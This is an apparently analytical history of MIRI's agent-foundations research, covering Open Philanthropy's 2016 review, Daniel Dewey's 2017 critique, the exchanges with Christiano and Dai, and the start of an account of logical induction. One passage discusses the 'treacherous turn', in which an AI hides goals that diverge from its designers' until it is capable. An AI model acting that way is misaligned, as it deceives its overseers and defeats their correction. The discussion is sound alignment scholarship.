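| A learner that faces several kinds of computation needs to know which kind is coming next. | Disputed. MIRI wanted a learner that faces all computations and finds the predictable ones. It can see which program has finished, when, and with what result. |
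| The proof is more complicated than standard methods require. | Disputed. MIRI deliberately dropped a common assumption, that the data are independent and follow one distribution, and wanted an unusual kind of guarantee. |
| Progress on counterfactual reasoning would help with logical uncertainty, but not the reverse. | Disputed. A program in a prisoner's dilemma against its copy must consider both "I cooperate" and "I defect", though one of them is logically impossible, so it needs a way to assign probabilities to such statements. |

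Soares did not reply to the first reviewer's sharpest remark, that allowing infinitely many forecasters and unlimited computing power was "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" when the original problem was a shortage of computing power. Soares's defence of *Inductive Coherence* would apply to EvOp too, but it wouldn't make EvOp a model of a reasoner with limited computing power.

### Why MIRI valued the two papers together

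Soares said that neither paper on logical uncertainty was "particularly compelling on its own". He cared about how they were related, and had said so before the reviews. In April 2016, *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* introduced them as perhaps MIRI's most significant results of the past year, because they separated two abilities that a good reasoner should have.

The first ability is to respect logical relations between statements, which *Inductive Coherence* achieves in the limit. The second, which the paper on delays attempts, is to learn from frequencies, for example by giving a distant digit of pi a 10% chance of being a 7 because about a tenth of the known digits are 7s.

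Neither method provides both. "Inductive Coherence" gives no reason to expect an inductively coherent reasoner to arrive at 10% for the digit of pi, and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gives no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities to add up correctly. MIRI had also found the two methods very hard to combine. Soares found this surprising and thought it a better reason to be interested in the papers than either algorithm.

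The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* had noticed the same thing in MIRI's announcement. They called the difficulty of reconciling the two ideas "perhaps more interesting" than the paper and could imagine it leading to work that excited them more, but they were still not very optimistic. By the time Soares replied, MIRI had an algorithm with both abilities, which it published in September 2016 as *Logical Induction*.

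## Daniel Dewey's 2017 argument that the research would probably not help

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it hoped to write more about MIRI's research. Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, followed up in July 2017 with an Effective Altruism Forum post on HRAD, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He put the chance that HRAD would be very helpful at about 10%, assuming researchers had first developed it to a high level.

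Dewey was giving his own view. Colleagues, technical advisers and MIRI's staff had commented on an earlier version of the post and raised plenty of objections, though some of their comments contradicted each other. He thought it very likely that parts of the post were mistaken even on the evidence he had, but he didn't know which parts. Rather than keep revising it for a long time, he chose to publish something imperfect that outsiders could argue with.

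### What Dewey accepted

Dewey agreed with much of MIRI's case. He found AIXI, Solomonoff's theory of prediction and ordinary causal decision theory unsatisfying as descriptions of how an AI system should reason, for most and perhaps all of the reasons MIRI gave. Like MIRI, he expected that people would eventually be unable to intervene in certain advanced systems, and he agreed that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried unless they could describe what an advanced system was doing in a way that made them confident it was aligned.

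MIRI hoped to get such a description from a theory of good reasoning, but Dewey thought developers were more likely to get it from how they trained the system.

He also thought highly of MIRI's researchers, whom he had been talking to for about five years, and this kept his estimates from falling further. Some of them were much more optimistic about HRAD than he was, and he said it would be wrong to give them only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth.

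### No record of helping with real AI systems

Dewey described HRAD as a "complete axiomatic approach". If it succeeded, researchers would have a set of axioms that fully described some aspect of reasoning, chosen because they were desirable in themselves or had desirable consequences.

Dewey could not find a case in which someone had used a complete description of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. AIXI and Solomonoff's theory were very close to what MIRI wanted to produce, but they didn't seem to have been useful for real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was claiming.

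Dewey saw two reasons such descriptions might be hard to use. First, carrying them out exactly would probably take too much computing power, so developers would need approximations, which might lose the properties that made the originals attractive. He said he had no evidence on this point. Second, the concepts might be unsuitable. For example, a neural network that learns to predict its next input might in theory be an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Even if that description were correct, it might not help an engineer understand how the network works or when it will fail.

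It was also possible that nobody had tried hard enough, and Dewey said that serious attempts were the most likely way for him to become more optimistic. In the comments, he suggested testing whether HRAD could help people understand how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, might go wrong. AlphaGo is a working system that faces logical uncertainty. The rules of Go determine which moves win, but no computer can work through all the possible continuations, so AlphaGo has to estimate the result of a calculation it can't finish.

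Soares replied that Dewey's observation seemed reasonable in general. He thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas AI researchers already used, such as penalising complicated hypotheses and searching through a tree of possible actions. He considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better examples of useful theory. Machine learning researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

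Probability theory describes one aspect of reasoning with a few axioms, and it guides practical work even though exact Bayesian calculations usually take too much computation. It is a good example of how a theory of this type can help. But Soares didn't name an HRAD result that had helped, which was the kind of evidence Dewey was missing.

Another reader compared HRAD to temporal logic, which programmers developed partly to state exactly what they want from programs that run several processes on the same data. Such programs often fail because two processes change the data at once, or because each waits forever for the other. Temporal logic can specify, for example, that any process that asks for a resource will eventually get it. This covers only a small part of a program's design, but it makes that part much easier to get right. The reader suggested that HRAD might produce similar partial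 specifications for AI. Dewey found the comparison interesting, but it gives HRAD a more modest goal, because the reader doubted that the result would completely describe any system.

Rice and Manheim point out that Dewey's argument also implies HRAD will be irrelevant if developers build advanced AI before the research succeeds. Dewey thought HRAD was less likely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because that AI would probably resemble the machine learning of 2017. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had said much the same about AI built within 20 years.

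### Few supporters among AI researchers

Dewey would have expected more AI researchers to champion HRAD if it were very promising. He thought a reasonable number of them would recognise good basic science about AI even in an unfamiliar style, and that they would be more interested if the work applied to systems like the ones they were building. The technical advisers' low opinion of HRAD was probably his biggest piece of evidence here, because he had talked to them at length and thought they were among the best-qualified outsiders to judge it.

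Dewey accepted that some of the lack of interest had social causes, such as MIRI's distance from academia and its unusual way of writing about its research. But the 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and some had been impressed by Fallenstein and Kumar's work, which is not what he would expect from people dismissing MIRI out of hand. Other topics MIRI had proposed had attracted more interest. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, had taken up corrigibility, the problem of making a system accept correction. If MIRI's reputation were the main obstacle, it should have put them off that topic as well.

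Dewey was pretty sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was "a very significant step forward" for philosophy, mainly because of conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated it seriously. It had convinced fewer professional philosophers than he would have expected, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't make the same allowance for HRAD's reception in AI, because he knew of no similar group of AI experts who had studied the work closely and been convinced. Decision theory is one of HRAD's topics, so he was in effect praising part of HRAD as philosophy while doubting that it would help anyone build safe AI.

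One commenter, who had been in machine learning for four years, didn't think the field's reaction was very informative, because most researchers had barely heard of these problems. That is a fair point about the field as a whole, but it hardly applies to the advisers, who knew MIRI's work well. However, Dai complained in the same discussion that all four advisers had a machine learning background or favoured an approach based on machine learning.

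### Training systems to reason as people do

Dewey's third reason for doubt was that he thought another approach was more promising. He called it "learning to reason from humans" and based it heavily on Paul Christiano's writing, but he meant a broader range of methods than Christiano's proposal.

Most AI systems in 2017 learned to make decisions as a by-product of learning something else, such as which actions earned the most reward. Dewey wanted developers to train the reasoning directly, using human demonstrations or human feedback on how the system reasoned. A system that recommended medical treatments, for example, might learn to check for allergies, weigh the evidence and ask a doctor when it was unsure, because people approved of each step. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through steps that people had endorsed. It could also learn the rules of thumb and sanity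 checks that people rely on when they don't know which theory of reasoning is correct.

He also wanted systems to recognise unfamiliar situations and respond cautiously, by checking with people more often. None of this seemed vastly harder to him than what AI systems could already learn. Christiano had argued that the imitation didn't need to be perfect, since a system needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that they don't want it to kill them. He expected a system with a roughly correct idea of human preferences to ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which would eventually lead it to the right behaviour.

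Under HRAD, researchers would have to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before anyone built the system. Dewey thought learning from people was much more likely to cope with unforeseen problems. If developers did need HRAD, he thought failures in earlier, weaker systems would probably reveal this in time.

This last step is the weakest part of his argument. If a system's goals diverge from its designers' only once it becomes more capable, as MIRI feared, its designers will see no sign of this while it is weak. Dewey acknowledged this problem, which Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". He was fairly sure that some failures would not appear early, but his argument relied on enough others doing so.

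He gave three reasons for not being more confident in the approach:

- It might be much harder to align a system far more powerful than a human if it used learned rules of reasoning instead of formally specified ones.
- Parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might turn out to be necessary to make the learning reliable.
- Hardly anyone had worked on the approach, so it might have problems that nobody knew about.

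### The argument over Christiano's alternative

Dai took up the last of these points in the comments. He considered Christiano's approach one of the most promising, but worried that it looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion. Several people at MIRI had apparently studied it without writing down their criticisms, and Christiano seemed to be the only person working on it. Different critics might each have found a different flaw and decided that one flaw wasn't so bad.

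Christiano agreed with the basic point. However, he was already writing code and pseudocode, so his proposal was concrete enough for people to criticise usefully. He also argued that the problems in his approach would turn up in MIRI's too:

| Problem in Christiano's approach | Where he expected MIRI to meet it |
|---|---|
| Machine learning can be unreliable in ways that matter for safety. | Solomonoff's predictor and MIRI's logical inductors have similar reliability problems. |
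| People must break difficult thinking into small steps that a person can carry out. | MIRI must break it into steps explicit enough for a computer chip, with every response decided in advance. |
| His definitions of what people would want after long reflection might not capture their values. | Yudkowsky's proposal, that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, was too vague to criticise in the same way. |

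If this was right, MIRI's research was more relevant to ordinary machine learning than it looked. But Christiano thought that would also be a good reason to work on the shared problems first and leave topics such as decision theory, self-reference and logical uncertainty for later.

Dai accepted the comparison for human values, but he didn't see how a solution to MIRI's problems would also solve Christiano's. Christiano planned to start with a person who spends, say, an hour on a task and trains an AI to do it in milliseconds. That AI could then spend an hour on something and train a more capable successor, and so on. MIRI's theory might have an agent search for the action that scores best on its utility function. Dai pointed out that this doesn't help the person at the start of the chain, who doesn't have a utility function.

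Dai also worried that a system using only methods its human overseer approves of might lose to a competitor without those limits. Dai thought HRAD at least offered some hope of moving the whole field away from AI designs that nobody understands. Another commenter thought that both programmes might do this in principle but were very unlikely to succeed.

Jacob Steinhardt, another of the technical advisers, said that Dai's argument could support either side, since Christiano had also spent far fewer words defending his ideas than MIRI had. Steinhardt felt he understood Christiano's approach better, although he had spent more time on MIRI's. Dewey agreed, and found the arguments for Christiano's work more solid even though Christiano was the only one making them. Dai answered that MIRI's case might be harder to follow precisely because critics had forced MIRI to address more objections. He also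 noticed that notes Christiano had added to one of his posts during 2016 made parts of the approach sound harder.

Dai was right that the comparison was premature. In an earlier exchange, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted in the comments, Christiano had put the chance that his overall approach could work at "something like 50-50". Christiano said MIRI's answer to the same question was "obviously not". Dewey was defending a wider family of methods, so he could be more confident than Christiano without inconsistency, but he was relying on research that had hardly begun.

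A reader also objected that HRAD would look better if AI improved very suddenly, because developers would then have only one chance to get everything right. Dewey wasn't convinced. He feared that trying to solve everything formally in advance might be riskier than building a system that accepts correction.

### How Dewey arrived at 10%

Dewey gave four figures in the post, and they measure different things. He put question marks after the 25% and the 75%.

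| Figure | What Dewey was estimating |
|---|---|
| 25% | The chance that HRAD would be applicable to advanced AI systems |
| 20% | The chance that HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI around the time advanced AI first became possible, if HRAD were mature and relatively little other alignment research had been done |
| 75% | The chance that other research, especially learning to reason from humans, was more promising than HRAD |
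| 10% | The chance that mature HRAD would be very helpful once other alignment research was taken into account |

The 20% combines his doubts about applicability with the lack of supporters among AI researchers. The 25% reflects the same doubts about applicability, so multiplying the two would count those doubts twice.

The 10% is higher than the 5% given by multiplying 20% by the remaining 25% chance that the alternatives were not more promising. Multiplying them would be wrong because HRAD could still help even if another approach was more promising. The two estimates also weren't independent, since Dewey said that serious problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about HRAD.

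Dewey didn't show how he got from 20% to 10%, and he seems to have used judgement rather than a formula. The drop implies that he expected other research to make HRAD unnecessary in about half the cases where it would have helped by itself.

Dewey treated the 10% as the figure that mattered for decisions. But it assumed that HRAD would reach maturity, so the chance that MIRI's actual research would make the difference was lower.

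### Why he still wanted to fund some of it

Dewey was "excited to support at least some HRAD work" for three reasons. A 10% chance of significantly helping to align advanced AI is large when the alternative may be a catastrophe. Other funders and AI researchers were much more likely to neglect HRAD than other safety research, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a real difference if HRAD turned out to matter. And MIRI could expand as soon as it had more money, whereas other technical safety work usually took a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time as well.

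However, Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants to come from more people understanding both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. HRAD was much less useful for this because it attracted so few AI researchers. This made him significantly more enthusiastic about funding other kinds of safety research.

Dewey wanted enough HRAD work to continue that people could learn whether he had underestimated it, and that other researchers could come across it and perhaps take it up. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that, and as far as he knew, MIRI's staff didn't think they were too few to keep making progress. He was therefore "ambivalent" about recommending that Good Ventures fund more HRAD research at MIRI.

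One reader suspected that Dewey would have found MIRI's size about right whatever it was, and suggested imagining the organisation at half or double the size. This is a good criticism, since Dewey gave no separate argument for the number of researchers needed. The same reader thought that even a 10% chance of the work being decisive would justify putting as many people on the problem as were available, but this leaves out other uses of the money, some of which Dewey thought were better. Rice and Manheim later found that people on different sides of the debate broadly agreed that it was worth pursuing several approaches to AI safety at once. That supports funding some HRAD work but doesn't settle how much.

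### Learning from human feedback by 2026

Dewey said he would be very surprised if learning from humans did not apply to early advanced AI systems, and he was right about this. Richard Ngo describes in *What just happened?* (2026) how Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI first used human feedback to teach simple behaviours in toy environments and then applied it to language models. One resulting model was InstructGPT. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT used the same kind of training.

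However, people were mostly judging the models' answers, whereas Dewey had wanted people to train and approve the reasoning. His main safety argument was that a harmful decision would need a series of human-endorsed steps, which doesn't apply to a system that learns only which answers people like. Ngo says Christiano's theory about how to supervise systems smarter than people was separated from the engineering almost immediately. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that the theory leaves the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the many AI copies it relies on.

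The training has made models better behaved, but not safe enough. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, by several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But this improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes, and models can still fail when someone tries to trick them. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, another 2026 post, rates the problem as less difficult than its author would have five years earlier, largely because of the properties of language models and the progress in aligning them. But it estimates that the work is only about 10–20% done and not on track to finish in time. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, but they fit Christiano's 2017 warning that reliability would be a problem for everyone.

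So far, competition has encouraged developers to adopt human feedback, because it makes AI systems more useful and easier to sell. Ngo describes the launch of ChatGPT as one of the events that did most to speed up AI, because it brought many billions of dollars into the field. He isn't confident that the acceleration was bad for the world, but he calls the launch a "colossal coordination failure" among people who were nominally working on alignment. Christiano has argued that human feedback mattered little to ChatGPT's impact, which Ngo disputes. Dewey's comparison left out the possibility that his preferred approach would speed up AI. The case Dai worried about, in which an overseer rejects a powerful but dangerous method that competitors are willing to use, has not yet arisen.

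### HRAD and deployed systems

There is still no clear example of a developer using an HRAD result to design or repair a deployed AI system. Ngo now works on agent foundations and would have good reason to mention one, but he says only that he is excited about the field as a way to align systems based on neural networks. He criticises Christiano for overlooking the possibility that developers could build advanced AI without understanding intelligence and then use a theory of intelligence to align it. If this works, Dewey was wrong to think that HRAD's concepts would probably not fit such systems, but in 2026 it is still a research plan.

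The lack of applications gives some support to Dewey's first reservation. It doesn't show whether his 20% estimate was too high or too low, because that figure assumed a mature theory, and MIRI moved its main effort to other research in the same year that he published it. Much of Dewey's remaining hope for HRAD came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the machine learning of 2017. The most capable systems are still neural networks, so by his own reasoning the estimate should now be lower.

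## Whether the 2016 review was a fair test

Dewey's argument relied heavily on the technical advisers' low opinion of HRAD. That evidence is much weaker if, as MIRI had predicted, the reviewers would have been just as lukewarm about good research.

### Soares's odds

Before the papers went out for review, Nick Beckstead asked MIRI how likely each one was to get a "good", "meh" or "bad" reception. Soares replied with percentages, adding that he hadn't thought hard about them and would probably change them if he did. The table compares his percentages for the external reviewers with what they wrote. The reviewers didn't use the labels "good", "meh" and "bad", so the last column is an interpretation.

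| Paper | Bad / meh / good | What the external reviewers thought | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% / 65% / 10% | A milestone that few people could have produced | Good |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Clear but not very interesting; not extremely impressive | Meh, meh |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | Faulty proofs and vague relevance; adds very little | Bad, bad |
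| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% / 35% / 25% | Reviews unpublished; "very mixed", according to Open Philanthropy | Unknown |
| The "grain of truth" paper | Good: at least 40% | No review | None |

Soares was right that good reviews would be rare. His odds for the five published external reviews add up to three meh reviews, between one and two bad ones and less than one good one. The actual reviews were two meh, two bad and one good, but the good one went to a paper that he had given only a 10% chance of getting a good review.

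Soares also anticipated much of what the reviewers would write. He thought most people would find *Inductive Coherence* well written and correct, but wouldn't know whether the mathematics was hard or what it was for. One reviewer found it clear and apparently correct but badly motivated. Soares expected a few complaints about missing references, and both reviewers named other research that the paper should have discussed. He also thought people would object that the paper on delays ignored standard simplifications, and the technical adviser made that objection.

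Another prediction supports MIRI's claim that the advisers lacked context. Soares said he would be very surprised if an adviser claimed to understand precisely why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty and still thought that *Inductive Coherence* had no bearing on it. No adviser claimed this in the reviews that Open Philanthropy published. The one who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* said they would have to "extrapolate a fair amount" to see how MIRI thought the work applied to safety. The adviser who reviewed the delays paper was "not entirely sure" what obstacles MIRI had in mind.

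His least accurate prediction was about the HOL paper. He thought most reviewers wouldn't understand it and a few would dismiss it because of Gödel's theorem, but the external reviewer understood it well and explained why the theorem didn't rule it out. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws in any of the papers. One reviewer of the delays paper found several, and the other wasn't convinced that all its arguments were correct.

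Soares was also too hopeful about the advisers. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 45% chance and the HOL paper a 50% chance that the advisers would judge its progress towards MIRI's own goals favourably. Both advisers who reviewed the HOL paper thought that, if the problem was real, the paper advanced a solution. The advisers whose reviews of the two logical uncertainty papers are public thought those papers did little to solve the problem.

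### What a predicted bad review can show

A lukewarm review is evidence against a paper only insofar as a worthless paper is more likely than a good one to get such a review. Suppose there is a 50% chance that *Inductive Coherence* was real progress. Soares believed it was, and still gave it an 80% chance of falling short of a good review. If a worthless paper would fall short 95% of the time (an invented figure), one such review lowers the probability of real progress only from 50% to 46%, and two independent ones lower it to 41%. A single good review would have raised it to 80%.

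On these assumptions the review could have helped MIRI a lot but could hardly have hurt it. But Open Philanthropy did not have to accept the 80%. The HOL review suggests that an outsider could recognise good work by MIRI without long discussions first, though it is only one review. Soares himself doubted that talking would change the advisers' view of that paper's importance much. He told Beckstead that an afternoon's conversation would raise his estimates a bit, "but not a ton".

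Predicting a poor reception also isn't evidence that the work was good. An organisation with weak papers would have made the same prediction, especially if it already knew what other referees thought. Soares had forwarded some earlier peer reviews to Beckstead and expected the external reviews of *Inductive Coherence* to resemble those it had received from IJCAI, a major AI conference.

Soares had predicted a bad review, but that doesn't answer the reviewers' reasons for their verdicts. The gaps in the delays proof, for example, were real regardless. When MIRI announced the grant, Soares called the reviewers' criticisms reasonable, saying he either agreed with them or thought the disagreement would take a longer conversation to resolve. He remained more confident than the reviewers that the papers were important steps. If the reviewers couldn't see this, he thought, either MIRI had explained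 the papers badly or their importance was inherently hard to judge from the papers alone.

Soares later said that Open Philanthropy had misunderstood his warning. He believed its staff took him to mean that the external reviews would carry little information but the advisers' reviews would still be useful. He had meant that the papers themselves were poor evidence about MIRI's technical work, and that the advisers would need to discuss the details with MIRI. He was surprised that Open Philanthropy gave the advisers' reviews so much weight. But Beckstead had asked him which results should count as informative, and in the part of the email that Soares published, he gave odds but didn't answer that question.

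### The choice of papers

Open Philanthropy used the same papers to judge both MIRI's new hires and its progress. It had sensible reasons for preferring work by newer staff and avoiding Christiano's collaborations, but newer staff's work is a poor guide to how much progress MIRI had made, because an organisation's best work may come from people who have been there longer.

The sample was also narrow. It covered logical uncertainty and reflective reasoning, but none of the results was mainly about decision theory. Dewey later called MIRI's decision theory a very significant step forward for philosophy, so the review left out the part of HRAD that he most admired.

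#### The "grain of truth" paper

Soares listed a fifth paper that Open Philanthropy did not send to reviewers, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein. It is about players who learn to predict one another. Suppose two people play a game repeatedly, and each starts with a list of strategies the other might be using. If the other's real strategy is on a player's list, that player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" and the player can learn from experience. Otherwise, the player may never learn to predict the other correctly.

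Each player works out the best reply to a whole list of strategies, and this is usually a harder calculation than any strategy on the list, so each player's real strategy is usually missing from the other's list. For example, if the list contains every strategy that a computer program could follow, no program can work out the best reply in general.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a large class of strategies that includes the best replies to its own members. Their players consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that themselves consult it. When giving a definite answer would make that answer false, the device answers at random. No real computer could contain one, but their paper solves a recognised problem in game theory, and a leading AI conference accepted it in 2016.

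Soares thought reviewers would find the paper left out of the review a fair bit more impressive than the HOL paper or *Optimal Predictors*. He later said it hadn't met Open Philanthropy's other criteria. This may have been because Christiano had written an earlier paper on reflective oracles with Fallenstein and Taylor. If so, a rule meant to prevent a conflict of interest excluded the paper Soares thought most likely to impress outsiders.

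#### Lewis's exchange with MIRI

MIRI asked donors for $750,000 that autumn, and Gregory Lewis, a member of the effective altruism community, responded with a long criticism. He thought the review had raised the worries that MIRI's research probably wouldn't help much with AI risk and that its results were unimpressive anyway. The first concerned him less, because he thought it was good for people to try different approaches to AI risk. He thought it was harsh to compare MIRI's output to an unsupervised graduate student's, since the comparison covered only a selection of MIRI's work. But he couldn't easily dismiss the review, because Open Philanthropy had hired academics for it and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda.

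Rob Bensinger of MIRI pointed out that Open Philanthropy had left out the "grain of truth" paper, the only one MIRI had sent that was written for publication and academic outreach. Soares added that the word "unimpressive" mostly reflected the paper on delays and, to a lesser extent, *Inductive Coherence*. He agreed that both results were easy once someone was looking for them, and said MIRI had finished the delays proof in less than a week.

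Soares was impressed by how Scott Garrabrant, both papers' main author, had arrived at the questions. Garrabrant had started from AIXI's failure to reason about itself. He had then separated the ability to respect logic from the ability to learn from patterns, and noticed that the obvious methods for the two conflicted. Soares thought the reviewers had mostly judged how hard it was to turn these ideas into proofs, and had missed the harder step of arriving at the ideas.

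Lewis replied that submitting technically weak papers would have been a surprising mistake, because everyone knew that donors worried about the technical quality of MIRI's work. In MIRI's place, he would have sent the papers that academics would rate most highly. He also thought it more likely that MIRI was doing the wrong research, or not much good research, than that nobody understood its work. He wrote that MIRI began to look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group" if even Dewey and Christiano, who had both worked with it before, couldn't see the value of its research.

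Soares called the choice of papers an honest miscommunication. Beckstead had asked for MIRI's most important results, and Soares counted the incompatibility of Garrabrant's two methods as one of them. He hadn't chosen the two papers for their difficulty. MIRI had published only ten papers related to its agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, so he had few to choose from. If he had wanted to impress the reviewers, he might have replaced Garrabrant's two papers with the "grain of truth" paper and one by Andrew Critch. Critch had shown that programs with limited computing power can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without being exploitable, even if they aren't identical.

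Critch's paper weakens MIRI's excuse. He joined the staff after August 2015, so it met the request for work by newer people. MIRI could have submitted a stronger paper and still met that condition. Still, a funder should want an organisation to send the work it considers important, even if other work would make a better impression. Open Philanthropy then gave external reviewers a form that asked about novelty and difficulty, and the two Garrabrant papers were unlikely to do well on either.

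Soares also took much of the blame for Dewey's difficulty in understanding the agenda. He had tried to answer Dewey's early questions about specific failures directly, when he should have said at once that MIRI didn't choose problems that way. Halfway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, which showed that Soares had failed to get many of his ideas across. Soares thought he should have asked Dewey to explain MIRI's views back to him much earlier.

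This makes a failure of communication more plausible than Lewis allowed, but it doesn't show that Dewey would have agreed with MIRI once he understood its case. When he wrote his 2017 essay, he had a clearer account of that case and still thought HRAD probably wouldn't help.

Lewis bet Carl Shulman $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be no more favourable. He lost in 2017, and the money went to MIRI.

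#### Proofs or theories

Cotton-Barratt (2016) made a related complaint in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*. He suspected that the review had measured how difficult MIRI's theorems were, whereas he cared more about whether MIRI was building a useful theory. He said he would be ecstatic if a bright graduate student spent one to three years on AI safety without supervision and produced what MIRI had. He was giving to MIRI for the first time, although he had previously thought its approach less than ideal.

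Jacob Steinhardt, one of the four advisers, replied with passages from the external reviews that asked about the theory. One reviewer had asked why the conditions in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones, and another had asked whether the delays paper described the problem it was meant to solve. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the review had been "significantly concerned" with theory-building. He thought the remaining disagreement was about what to conclude when researchers can't explain the value of their work clearly. He gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, and Open Philanthropy was more sceptical.

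Steinhardt was right about what the reviewers considered, but they judged each paper's definitions separately, while MIRI's main claim was about the conflict between the two. Open Philanthropy did send reviewers of the delays paper a link to MIRI's post about both papers, and one of them quoted from it. But the question on the form was how significant that paper's results were, and the reviewers answered that question.

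### The choice of judges

In 2017, Dai worried that the technical advisers' leaning towards machine learning might have given them a shared blind spot. Steinhardt answered that he was quite critical of deep learning, and that he couldn't think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano. Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and moved towards machine learning over time, so he could hardly have rejected MIRI's approach through ignorance.

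Dai replied with the names of other people who knew the work from an online forum about agent foundations, including Stuart Armstrong, Abram Demski, Vadim Kosoy and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. The list shows how hard it was to find independent experts. Demski had co-written *Inductive Coherence* and Kosoy had written *Optimal Predictors*, so neither could have reviewed his own paper. Benson-Tilsen had written a paper with Soares and later joined MIRI. Armstrong, who had proposed utility indifference, might have been a reasonable choice because he had experience of both MIRI's subject and its criticism.

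Dai also compared the review with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, then the best-known organisation pursuing a rival approach. Two of the four people who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI, Christiano and Amodei, were by then working at OpenAI. Dai saw no sign that Open Philanthropy had consulted similarly involved advisers likely to be critical of OpenAI, such as HRAD researchers. Steinhardt still thought the OpenAI grant was a good idea, but agreed that the public account didn't reflect well on Open Philanthropy. He wasn't sure that adding HRAD researchers as advisers would solve the problem, and noted that Open Philanthropy regularly consulted MIRI's staff.

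The comparison is good evidence that Open Philanthropy applied different standards to the two organisations. It doesn't show that the advisers were wrong about MIRI, because the remedy for scrutinising OpenAI too little was to scrutinise it more. The advisers' background was also relevant, because they had to judge whether MIRI's theory would help with future AI systems, and the most capable systems did turn out to be products of machine learning.

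A bigger problem is that the advisers were not independent of each other. The reviewer of the delays paper revised part of their assessment after talking to other reviewers. One adviser on the HOL paper partly explained their scepticism by citing an essay by Christiano. The adviser on the delays paper also listed six pieces of research as doing more to address the problem of learning with limited computing power. Four were by Christiano or Steinhardt, and the adviser called the list a very biased sample. Several sceptical reviews from this group are therefore weaker evidence than the same number from independent reviewers.

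The external reviewers were more independent, but some couldn't answer the questions Open Philanthropy most needed answered. When asked how hard the results in *Inductive Coherence* were to obtain, one reviewer left the question blank and the other said they couldn't judge. One reviewer of the delays paper believed that no earlier paper had considered delays without a fixed limit, while the other named two that had. Both advisers on the HOL paper said they weren't well qualified to judge its technical merit.

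### What a better test would have needed

The simplest improvement would have been to wait for *Logical Induction*, which MIRI published a month after Open Philanthropy awarded the grant. External reviewers could then have read it with Garrabrant's two earlier papers and judged whether the conflict between the two methods had led to progress. Soares had already suggested that the two earlier papers would look better as a pair. He guessed that Scott Aaronson, a well-known theoretical computer scientist, or someone of similar ability would be at least a little excited by the pair, but would still call the work very preliminary.

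Open Philanthropy also needed two samples of papers. MIRI could have chosen the first to show its strongest results, with Christiano recusing himself wherever he had been involved. The second, drawn from work by recent hires, would have shown what more funding was likely to produce.

Reviewers could also have rated papers by other researchers on the same form. Without those ratings, nobody knows how often a computer scientist is "not extremely impressed" by decent theoretical work outside their own specialty. If comparable papers from university groups had received much the same reviews, the lukewarm reception would have been weak evidence about MIRI in particular, whereas clearly better reviews for those papers would have made Soares's forecast a much weaker defence.

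Before giving a verdict, each adviser could also have written a short statement of why MIRI thought a result mattered and let MIRI correct it. That would have caught the misunderstandings with Dewey sooner. If advisers had then stated the case to MIRI's satisfaction and still rejected it, MIRI could no longer have blamed the short time they had spent on the papers.

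## Logical induction and the larger grants that followed

When MIRI published *Logical Induction* in September 2016, Open Philanthropy had already decided on its first grant. Scott Garrabrant wrote the paper with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor. It describes one method that both respects logical relations between statements and learns from how often similar statements turn out to be true, abilities that Garrabrant's earlier papers had treated separately. A year later, an outside researcher's praise for this result helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give MIRI much more money.

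### A market in mathematical statements

A hypothetical market sells shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30%. The reasoner sets new prices every day and has to buy and sell at those prices. Meanwhile, a slow process releases more theorems, as when mathematicians add checked proofs to a database.

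Each day, traders look at the prices and decide what to buy and sell. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Its wealth depends on unproved statements, so the paper considers every valuation of its shares that simple logic allows, given the theorems released so far. A trader exploits the market if its losses never exceed some fixed amount under any of these valuations, while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

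Suppose a statement costs 30 cents and its negation costs 50 cents. A trader can buy both for 80 cents, and the pair is worth $1 because one of them must be true. The trader gains 20 cents without knowing what the statement means. If such prices kept appearing, the trader could repeat this forever, so the sum of the two prices must approach $1.

#### The digits of pi

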